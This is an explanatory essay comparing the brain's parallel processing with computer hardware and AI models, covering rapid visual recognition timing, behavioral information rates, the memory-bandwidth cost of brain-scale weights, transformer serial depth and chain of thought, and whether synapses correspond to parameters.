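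People might manage the animal-detection task without recognizing an animal, because photographs of animals tend to have natural backgrounds and a crude impression of the whole scene is easy to compute. Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* using eye movements. People can begin to move their eyes toward an animal after as little as 120 milliseconds, while their earliest manual responses take 250 to 270. In the study, people detected the animal before they could tell what kind of scene it was in, which counts against the idea that they infer the animal from the scene.

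### Shorter exposures

The brain continues to process a picture after it disappears, so a 20-millisecond flash allows more than 20 milliseconds of processing. To limit this processing, researchers follow the picture with a mask, a second image that interferes with the processing of the first. *The time course of visual processing* used masks in the animal task. Accuracy rose quickly as the delay before the mask increased, then leveled off at about 40 to 60 milliseconds.

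People had not finished recognizing the animal when the mask appeared. Each stage of the visual system probably needs only a few tens of milliseconds to pass on most of what it has extracted, so a later mask disrupts the early stages after they have finished their work on the picture. Recognition as a whole takes longer because the signal has to pass through the stages one after another.

Other experiments with masks give similar times. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* describes one in which Potter and Faulconer showed people line drawings and words between masks of random lines and pieces of letters. People needed 44 milliseconds to get half of the drawings right and 46 milliseconds to get half of the words right.

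Potter also showed pictures in rapid sequences, so that each picture masked the one before. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reviews these studies. When people knew in advance which scene to look for, they found it more often than expected by chance at 113 milliseconds per picture. In a later study, they learned the target only after seeing a sequence of six pictures, and they still beat chance at less than 80 milliseconds per picture. They did not beat chance at 80 milliseconds when the pictures contained only coarse patterns of light and dark.

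*Minimal exposure durations reveal visual processing priorities for different stimulus attributes* used one of the newest displays, which can show a picture for an arbitrarily short time. People needed the shortest exposure to detect that something had appeared, and progressively longer ones for the brain to process it as an object, a face, and a face with a particular emotion. Turning a face upside down changed the exposure needed, but changing its expression did not.

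Mamassian and Wexler objected that such thresholds may partly measure how much light the eye needs, because a very short flash can have the same effect as a longer, fainter one. *Reply to “The meaningfulness of searching for minimal exposure duration to understand visual perception”* (2026) answers that an upright face and the same face upside down contain the same amount of light, so light alone cannot explain why people are more sensitive to one of them. The dispute hardly affects the hundred-step argument, which depends on the time from the picture's appearance to its recognition. The best evidence for that time is still the 150 milliseconds from the scalp recordings and the 120 milliseconds from eye movements.

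### Matching patterns and following a chain

The timing evidence shows that recognition takes few steps. A task with so few steps can still be large, as a small example shows. Suppose a picture has four pixels, each either white (+1) or black (−1), and a network has stored three patterns, with one unit for each. Each unit's weights are the pixels of its pattern, so its weighted sum is high if the input resembles the pattern and low if it does not. The input is (+1, +1, −1, +1), which matches none of the patterns exactly.

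| Stored pattern | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 | 2 |
| B: (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 | −2 |
| C: (−1, +1, +1, −1) | −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 | −2 |

Pattern A wins, with three of its four pixels matching. None of the three sums depends on another, so all three units can work at the same time. The four multiplications within each sum are also independent, and a neuron can add thousands of inputs at once as their charges combine. To pick the winner, each unit can send signals that suppress the others until only the strongest remains active. Feldman and colleagues called this arrangement a winner-take-all network. Storing 50,000 patterns would require more units, but the sums would still take only one step.

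In other calculations, each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, we could start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, add 1 and keep the last two digits, which gives 10, 1, 2, 5, 26 and 77. Nobody can calculate the 26 before someone has calculated the 5, so adding more people doesn't help. If each step took a neural circuit 5 milliseconds, a thousand steps would take 5 seconds however many neurons were available, unless there was a shortcut.

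Many long calculations can finish sooner if parts of them run at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps. But if 512 people each add one pair, 256 people then add pairs of the results, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. Whether a task suits a parallel machine therefore depends partly on the method used.

Kurzweil's contrast between the chess master, who recognizes positions, and the program, which searches through them, illustrates both the strength of the parallel explanation and a gap in it. Suppose that a network describes a board by 768 yes-or-no features, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Comparing the board with the master's 50,000 remembered positions would then take

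50,000 × 768 ≈ 38 million multiplications

A slow machine that did these one at a time, at 200 a second, would need more than two days. A network with 38 million connections, less than a millionth of Kurzweil's 10¹⁴, could do them all in a single step. Real masters surely do not store positions this literally, but the example shows how recognition can be a large task and still be quick.

The contrast with the chess program leaves a gap, because a search through chess positions also divides well. Different processors can examine different lines of play at once, and only the moves within a line have to come in order. The slowness of neurons explains why a person cannot search a billion positions one after another, but not why a person with billions of neurons cannot search thousands of them at once. Zheng and Meister raise this puzzle in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). A player who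 could evaluate many lines in parallel would have a powerful advantage, yet even grandmasters consider them one at a time.

### Luo's comparison of the brain and the computer

Liqun Luo, a neurobiologist at Stanford University, compares the brain with a personal computer in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), which he adapted from his textbook. He bases his case for parallelism on the properties of their parts.

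| | Personal computer | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations in a row, per second | 10 billion | at most 1,000 |
| Precision of one quantity | 1 in 4.2 billion (32-bit number) | 1 in 100 at best |
| Contacts of each basic unit | 3 per transistor | about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs per neuron |

A computer's parts are 10 million times faster than the brain's and millions of times more precise. But a professional tennis player can follow a 160-mile-per-hour serve, run to the right spot and return the ball within a few hundred milliseconds. Luo says the player's brain does this with about a tenth of the power a personal computer uses.

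Part of the process is serial, since signals have to travel from the eye to the brain and then through the spinal cord to the muscles. Luo attributes the speed to parallel processing at each stage. The image of the ball activates many light-sensitive cells in the retina, which pass their signals to several kinds of neuron at once. After only two or three synapses, separate circuits have extracted the ball's position, direction and speed. The motor cortex then sends commands to the legs, trunk, arms and wrist in parallel.

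Luo also describes a second benefit of having many inputs. If 100 neurons report the same quantity, each with an error of 1%, and their errors are independent, a neuron that averages them reduces the error to

1% ÷ √100 = 0.1%

or about 1 in 1,000. This matters for the benchmark, because a hundred neurons that improve precision in this way are not doing a hundred different calculations. A digital machine whose numbers are already precise would not need to copy them, so a count of the brain's connections would overstate what it needs.

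It is uncertain how much of the brain works like this. Zheng and Meister doubt that noise explains why the brain has so many neurons. They cite experiments in which a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex could distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey. They also point out that each spot in a primate's field of view has only one retinal neuron of each type, with little overlap. If they are right, Luo's averaging saves a machine less than the arithmetic suggests.

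### Parallel hardware and the kind of program

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the hundred-step rule reveals little about the mind. They were defending, against the connectionists, the view that thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols, much as a computer program does. In their view, the hundred-step rule concerns only the hardware. It excludes the absurd idea that the brain runs programs the same way an electronic computer does, but a program made of rules and symbols could also do many things in parallel. They were also unsure that a spike was the right unit for counting steps, since neurons affect one another in other ways too. If the true steps are shorter, more of them fit into half a second.

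Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that limits on hardware do rule out some programs. One way to add two numbers is to take 1 away from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but this method would take them a million steps, so they must use a different one. Even if the brain could fit in a hundred times as many steps as Feldman thought, the limit would be 10,000, still far too few for this method. Chater and Oaksford accepted that some program of rules and symbols might fit within the limit, but they wanted defenders of such programs to produce one, since these programs typically needed millions of machine operations.

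Neither side disputed that the brain's hardware is parallel, as Kurzweil's second premise requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection is a stronger challenge to his third premise, because if a parallel brain could be running symbolic rules, its parallelism doesn't prove that recognizing patterns is its basic method. They also observed that most circuits in an ordinary 1980s computer were electrically active at every moment, even though its program ran one instruction at a time. Likewise, simultaneous activity in 10¹⁴ synapses would not by itself amount to 10¹⁴ useful calculations.

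### How many synapses take part

The synapses are not all active at once. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few spikes per second, so most neurons probably do not fire during the 150 milliseconds it takes to spot an animal, and their synapses carry no signal in that time.

A defender of the benchmark can reply that inactive inputs also carry information. In the four-pixel example, an input of zero would also affect which pattern wins. The brain also needs connections for every object it might have to recognize, even if it uses few of them for any one picture. This is a good reason to count all the synapses as memory, but not to multiply them all by 200 calculations per second, as Kurzweil did, because that treats every connection as busy all the time.

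Loops complicate this explanation further. Feldman and colleagues gave the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube in two ways, each with a different corner in front. Their network for it had 26 units and 138 links. Units for the same view supported one another through two-way links, units for different views suppressed one another, and signals went back and forth until one view prevailed. The same few units therefore took part in many successive steps. In the brain too, most connections do not come straight from the eyes. According to *The restless brain*, synapses carrying incoming visual signals make up fewer than 10% of the synapses in the layer of the primary visual cortex that receives those signals, and in the relay station they pass through on the way.

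Loops let recognition involve more steps than there are stages between the eye and the cells that respond to objects, but every trip around a loop takes time, so the hundred-step limit still holds. The fastest recognition leaves little time for loops. A puzzling or ambiguous picture can take longer to recognize, and the brain may then go around the loops many times.

The weakest point in the case for the benchmark is the number of connections. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an artificial network from 2012 that learned to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 650,000 units. The primary visual cortex has about 100,000 neurons in each half of a square millimeter, so the same number of neurons would occupy

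650,000 ÷ 100,000 × 0.5 ≈ 3 square millimeters

of cortex. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, but that number flatters it in comparison with a brain. Many of its units apply the same weights to different parts of the image, and a brain would need separate synapses for each part. Counting every multiplication as a separate synapse gives about 700 million, which is still more than 100,000 times below 10¹⁴.

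People recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of object, and they do so in moving scenes while also listening, walking and talking. This must take more connections than AlexNet had, but the extra connections support the range of things a person can do. The speed of recognition doesn't show how many connections that range requires, since the hundred-step argument would work just as well for a brain with a thousandth of the synapses.

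### Ten bits per second

If parallel connections were the key to human thinking in general, people should be able to think about many things at once. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how fast people can act on information, and most were around 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Other rates come from memory contests and from competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded.

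| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 s | 10 |
| Studying a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Memorizing random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 4.9 |

The number of bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one possibility. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so knowing the order takes about 226 bits. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated the capacity for controlling one's own thinking at only 3 to 4 bits per second. The rates are higher for reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and for recognizing objects, at 30 to 50.

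The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total, which is roughly 10⁸ times the rate of behavior. The size of the gap depends on where one measures it and whose estimates one uses. *The restless brain* gives 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and only 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex, which is still a thousand times what a typist uses.

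Zheng and Meister think the brain works in two ways. The outer brain, as they call it, is close to the senses and muscles and handles millions of signals in parallel. The inner brain chooses what to do and pursues one task at a time. At a party, the ears pick up every conversation in range, but a listener can follow only one. Yet the primary visual cortex, in the outer brain, and the prefrontal cortex, which helps the inner brain plan and decide, have about a billion neurons each, in very similar circuits. Massive parallelism may well explain how people see so fast, but it does not let them plan several things at once. The number of connections in a region is therefore a poor guide to how much it can do at once.

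One common reply is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times*, in an article by Zimmer (2024), that the finding was "airtight" for conscious tasks. But as Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports, he added that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has an interest in showing that the brain can use a faster connection, put a number on this. If a body has 14 major groups of joints, each group can be in 10 positions, and the brain sets them 10 times a second, posture alone takes

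14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

The calculation assumes that every joint can take any position independently of the others. Real limbs move smoothly and together, so each position is largely predictable from the one before, and the true figure must be lower. Zheng and Meister would also exclude most of that figure on principle. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits include only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses, and not slight differences in how hard they press it.

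A more basic problem with using the 10 bits to measure the brain's computing power is that the number of bits in a choice does not depend on how much work went into it. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one takes about 5 bits, whether the player decides in a second or thinks for ten minutes. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second was an estimate of the work, so a low rate of choices does not refute it.

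It remains unclear what the inner brain does with its billions of neurons. Zheng and Meister suggest that everyday life consists of thousands of small tasks, such as checking a mirror while driving, and that people switch between them several times a second. Making tea involves 45 of these tasks. The prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, one for each task, and the machinery for switching between them. Zheng and Meister call the idea very speculative. If it is correct, a large share of the synapses there would not be in use at any given moment.

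## What human-scale parallelism would mean in a machine

Parallelism is the number of operations a system performs at once, and throughput is the number it performs per second. Kurzweil's benchmark of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second measures throughput. A machine can reach it without performing 10¹⁴ calculations at once, because a computer's parts are so much faster than neurons that far fewer of them can do the same amount of work.

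### Fast units in place of many slow ones

| | Number of units | Calculations per second, each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's brain | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| A machine with fast parts | 10⁷ | 2 billion | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Each fast unit does the work of many connections by handling them in turn. A connection that calculates 200 times a second takes 5 milliseconds for each calculation. In that time, a unit that does two billion calculations a second can do 10 million, one for each of 10 million connections. Ten million such units cover all 10¹⁴ connections before the next round begins.

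Many slow units can't always replace a few fast ones, because extra units don't shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. A chain of 1,000 steps takes 5 seconds at 200 steps per second, but half a microsecond at two billion. If 1% of a program's work has to happen in order, adding processors can make the program at most 100 times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

Today's AI chips have a great many parts, and those parts are fast. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, a chip that does many calculations in parallel) went on sale in 2026 and can do 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Three Rubin chips exceed Kurzweil's benchmark, which is 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at two FLOP per calculation.

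### The cost of moving weights

Arithmetic is only part of the job. A synapse keeps its strength in the place where the signal arrives, but most computers store weights in memory and have to carry them to the arithmetic units each time they use them. If each weight takes up one byte (8 bits), 10¹⁴ weights fill 100 terabytes. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes

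100,000 gigabytes ÷ 288 gigabytes per chip ≈ 348 chips

Reading all the weights 200 times a second means moving 20,000 terabytes per second. Each chip can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, so this takes

20,000 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 1,042 chips

| Requirement | Amount | One Rubin chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 3 |
| Storage | 100 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes | 348 |
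| Reading the weights | 20,000 terabytes/s | 19.2 terabytes/s | 1,042 |

NVIDIA sells the chips in racks of 72, so 1,042 of them would fill about 15 racks. Its design for a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip with overhead included. At that rate, the 1,042 chips would draw 2.6 megawatts. The chip count assumes peak speeds, so a real system would need more. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the storage and the traffic but reduce precision.

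Although 1,042 chips can read the weights fast enough, they would use only about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has grown. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold.

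Language models have this problem whenever they generate text. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it produces its answer one token at a time. *A3C3* (2026) explains that each new token requires moving all the model's weights from memory to the arithmetic units. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that generation speed depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, not on its peak arithmetic speed.

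### Sharing the cost among users

Companies reduce this cost by serving many users together, a practice called batching. The chip fetches a weight once and uses it in the calculations for every user in the batch. A Rubin chip can do about 911 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Each one-byte weight needs 2 FLOP per user, so the chip can serve

911 ÷ 2 ≈ 456 users

before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. If 456 users share the 1,042 chips, each user's share is about 2.3 chips, which is what the arithmetic alone would require.

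In practice batching saves less, because a language model also keeps a store of intermediate results for each user's text, called the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. The chips have to read each user's cache separately, so batching does not reduce that traffic. It also doesn't speed up the answer for any one user. A brain is like a machine with a single user, so a machine that ran one copy of a brain-sized network could not share the work of moving its weights among many users.

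The machine could avoid much of the traffic by fetching weights only when it needed them. If a signal reached each synapse once a second on average instead of 200 times, the machine would have to move only 100 terabytes per second. Six Rubin chips could manage that in principle, although it would still take 348 to hold the weights. But the active synapses would be scattered through memory, and computers read scattered items much less efficiently than long continuous blocks.

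Engineers have also tried to put memory and arithmetic in the same place, as the brain does. Wright and colleagues report that the largest programmable chips of this kind hold fewer than 10⁸ parameters, so 10¹⁴ would take more than a million chips. The startup Taalas has built a language model with 8 billion parameters permanently into a chip. The chip produces about 10,000 tokens a second for one user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. At that density, 10¹⁴ weights would need 12,500 chips, and none of the weights could change after manufacture, unlike a brain's synapses, which can keep changing as it learns.

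### Machines with about 10¹⁴ connections

Four groups have built systems that match or approach the brain's number of connections. Two of the systems simulate networks of spiking neurons. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation run on Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The other two systems are for training artificial neural networks. Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate, announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system in 2021, and *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) describes software for training very large models on a supercomputer with over 37 million cores.

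| System | Connections | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2012 | 137 trillion synapses | 1,542 times slower than real time | Half a second of simulated activity |
| Cerebras, 2021 | Room for 120 trillion parameters | None reported at this size | No trained model reported |
| Ma and colleagues, 2022 | "Capability" to train 174 trillion parameters | Over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 14.5 trillion parameters | A test of speed and scale |
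| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 100 trillion synapses | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s; ratio to real time not reported | Simulated activity without learning |

An earlier IBM simulation, on 16 racks of the same type of computer, had 16 trillion synapses and ran 388 times slower than real time. The larger run used all 96 of Sequoia's racks, with 1.5 petabytes (1,500 terabytes) of memory, and was 1,542 times slower than real time. It simulated 500 steps of one millisecond each, which would have taken about 13 minutes at that speed.

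The network was a model of TrueNorth, a chip architecture IBM was developing. The researchers based the network's large-scale wiring on data from macaque monkeys. It had 530 billion simplified neurons, about six times as many as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron. Wong and colleagues said they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. They chose 10¹⁴ synapses because the US military research program that funded the work had set that goal.

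CerebroSim is closer to human anatomy. Its 86 billion neurons follow the distribution of gray matter in brain scans, and other scans determine how strongly its regions connect. But its synapses have random strengths that never change, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to model learning across a whole brain. They used the simulation to compare normal activity with activity in epilepsy and showed results for 5,638 neurons. They acknowledged a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals brain scanners record.

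The simulator regenerates a neuron's synapses whenever it fires instead of storing all 100 trillion. A random-number formula produces them from a seed, so the same neuron always gets the same ones. In a test on a small part of the model, this technique and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regeneration works because the synapse strengths are random. A trained network would have to store what it had learned, so CerebroSim doesn't demonstrate storage of 10¹⁴ independent values, which is the memory half of Kurzweil's benchmark.

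The simulation's speed is another sign of how much moving data slows computation. The 18,432 nodes (separate computers within the supercomputer) have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The simulation achieved about 1% of that, since most neurons are silent at each step and the few spikes cause scattered reads from memory and many tiny messages between nodes. Even so, 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is close to Kurzweil's figure. The simulation matched that speed and the brain's synapse count, but it produced only a pattern of spikes and could not perform a task.

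The computing power a simulation needs also depends on how much biological detail it includes. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 model with as many neurons as CerebroSim and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 GPUs. They also cite a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku for only 26 billion synapses. That is about 180,000 synapses per node, compared with 5.4 billion in CerebroSim. LineShine's nodes are more powerful than Fugaku's, but much of the difference comes from the mouse simulation's far more detailed neuron models.

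Neuromorphic machines run spiking networks on specially designed hardware instead of simulating them on ordinary processors. *Constructive community race* (2025) treats a "full-density" network, which keeps all the connections of the tissue it represents, as a common test that has driven improvements in these machines. Passing this test shows that the hardware can run a realistic circuit quickly, but the circuit doesn't have to do anything intelligent.

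The work on the two training systems doesn't show that a model of this size would learn anything useful. Cerebras showed only how one could fit in its system, and Ma and colleagues showed only that their software could handle one. Cerebras planned to keep the weights in a separate memory unit of up to 2.4 petabytes and stream them to its chip as needed. That is 20 bytes per parameter instead of one, presumably because training has to store other values alongside each weight.

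Training takes far more computation than a test of capacity. For each token of text, a model needs about 6 FLOP per weight, of which 2 are for processing the token and 4 for working out how to change the weights. If a model used all of its 10¹⁴ weights for every token and trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would need

6 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly the speed that Ma and colleagues reported, a full training run with as many connections as the brain would take 190 years, so it was out of reach when these systems appeared. It is within the range of large data centers in 2026. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data center would need about 100 days at its peak speed of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or longer at realistic speeds.

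### Why one pass through a network has limits

Even a machine with enough memory and throughput may lack serial depth. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, and each token can draw on information from earlier ones. This suits parallel hardware well, but the number of layers stays the same however long or difficult the prompt is.

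Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how many steps in a row some of Google's Gemma 3 models can perform before they write a token. They counted an operation on one or two numbers as one step, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

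For 1,024 tokens this gives 11,522 steps, and for 131,072 tokens it gives 11,662. The model does far more work on the longer text, but nearly all of the extra work is parallel.

The same method gives a rough comparison with the brain. A simple neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 12 steps: one to multiply the inputs by their weights, ten to add them and one to apply its threshold. The hundred neural steps that fit into half a second would then come to 1,200 of these smaller steps. A single pass through the largest Gemma model could be up to ten times as deep as quick human recognition, although real neurons are more complicated.

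*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a general limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, a threshold circuit of constant depth can do everything the transformer does. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. Its width can grow with the length of the input.

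The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. It includes many useful tasks, but most researchers believe it leaves out some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in reasonable time. If they are right, one pass of a transformer cannot exactly solve every system of linear equations or every planning problem. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff, because the parallelism that lets companies train very large models efficiently may also restrict what those models can compute.

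The proof applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a transformer may still solve short cases of the same problems easily. It also concerns exact answers, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Adding layers or widening the network would raise the input length at which the model starts to fail, but a network of any fixed size would still fail on long enough inputs.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

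*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that more parallel computation alone is not enough for many problems in reasoning, decision-making and the prediction of physical systems, so further progress requires more steps in sequence. The paper compares a set of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle. Both might take the same total amount of computation, but many people could divide up the easy puzzles, while each blank in the hard one depends on the others.

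Their simplest formal example is Rule 110, a procedure for updating a row of zeros and ones. A cell becomes 0 if it and its right-hand neighbor are both 0, or if it and both of its neighbors are 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. If every cell outside the row counts as 0, a row of five cells develops like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 |
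| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 |

Five processors could update the five cells at the same time, but they could not start step 4 before finishing step 3. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A general shortcut for predicting its rows would therefore be a shortcut for every step-by-step program, and few computer scientists think one exists.

A network can sometimes make up for a lack of depth with extra width, but the width it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose the number of connections has to double each time a problem grows by one element. A network that needs two connections for one element would need 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, for 46 elements, and more than 100 trillion for 47. For a problem like this, adding a few more steps is more effective than adding even as many connections as a brain has.

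A process can have many steps without having much serial depth. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start with random noise and repeatedly refine the whole image. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network doing the refining has constant depth, the diffusion model is still limited to TC⁰, no matter how many rounds it runs.

The main weakness of the hypothesis is that a problem's worst cases differ from the cases people care about. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most examples that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be enough. A weather forecast, for example, is useful without being exact. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) accepts the hypothesis and applies it to long tasks such as repeatedly fixing and improving code, but describes current hardware as close to the worst possible match for such serial work.

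### Written reasoning as extra steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover a model that reads its own output. When a language model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought), each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The last layer's results can then influence the first layer, so the model gets another full set of steps. With Rule 110, the model could write down each row and use it to work out the next.

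Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the benefit of writing out intermediate steps depends on how many the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve many more problems that involve following a sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

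Tests on real models fit this pattern in part. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning helped three models with mathematics but gave about zero gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the ARC benchmark. The study explains the difference by classing mathematics as inherently serial and the other two as TC⁰. Those labels are loose, because the theory describes how a problem gets harder as its input grows, and a fixed set of exam questions does not grow. A simpler explanation is that many exam questions mainly require recalling a fact, which takes few steps.

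When a model reasons in writing, the time spent moving weights matters again, because every token needs another pass through them. On the 1,042 chips in the earlier example, a model that used all 10¹⁴ weights could write at most 200 tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 50 seconds. The same chips could read the weights of a model with 10¹² parameters up to 20,000 times a second, which would cut the minimum time to half a second.

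That second figure is optimistic because the chips have to exchange small messages during every pass, and Ma and Patterson point out that network delay matters more than bandwidth for such messages. For a single user, a larger model runs fewer steps per second on the same hardware, so an engineer who builds a machine with 10¹⁴ weights gives up some of the speed advantage that computers have over neurons.

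## Are synapses comparable to parameters?

The resources needed to store and move 10¹⁴ weights matter for the benchmark only if a machine needs one weight for every synapse. Kurzweil assumed it does when he allowed one stored value per connection. This is a reasonable first guess, since synapses and weights both have adjustable strengths, and the information in a network is spread across many of them.

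But a computer can use one parameter in thousands of places. Unlike an ordinary parameter, a synapse varies in strength from moment to moment, and its position in the network also stores information.

### One parameter in many places

Image-recognition networks such as AlexNet save parameters by reusing weights across a picture. If a network applies one grid of 3 × 3 weights at 100 × 100 positions, it makes

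9 × 10,000 = 90,000 connections

but stores only nine numbers. Training improves all the positions at once, whereas in the visual cortex, learning that improves the synapses for one part of the field of view does not automatically improve those for the other parts. Language models share weights too. A transformer applies the same ones to every token of a prompt (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average a little shorter than an English word).

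Many recent models also leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. In a design called a mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Developers therefore publish both the total number of parameters and the number that are active, meaning used for one token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about one trillion, of which 32 billion are active.

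Most neurons are silent at any given moment too, so the total number of parameters is the better one to compare with synapses as a store of knowledge. The number of active parameters matters for how much calculation is done.

Anyone can download these two models and check their parameter counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so any figures for those are outside estimates. If the largest have about 10¹² parameters, as Wright and colleagues estimate, that is 0.5% of the brain's roughly 200 trillion synapses.

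### Strengths that don't stay fixed

A model's parameters usually stay the same once training ends, and each one has the same effect every time the model uses it. A synapse's effect varies. A spike that reaches it may release no neurotransmitter, and a rapid burst of spikes can strengthen or weaken it for a few seconds. Language models keep this kind of short-lived information in the key-value cache, so synapses do some things that a model's parameters do not.

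Synapses also form and disappear. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny knobs on the surface of a dendrite. According to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, up to 15% of the spines in a rodent's sensory cortex and about 5% of those in its motor cortex turn over each day. A count of 200 trillion synapses therefore describes a single moment, and some of those synapses may disappear before they store anything lasting.

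### How many bits a synapse can hold

The size of a synapse is closely related to its strength, and researchers can measure size in preserved tissue. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used this relationship in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015) to estimate how precisely a brain sets the strength of its synapses. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, from electron microscope images. The block measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometers and contained 449 synapses, including 287 on spines that lay completely inside it.

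In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both had received the same spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving neuron, so learning should have made them equally strong. Any difference in their size shows how imprecise the process is. The group found 10 such pairs in the block and 7 more in tissue from two other rats. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly identical, typically varying by 8.3% around their average volume.

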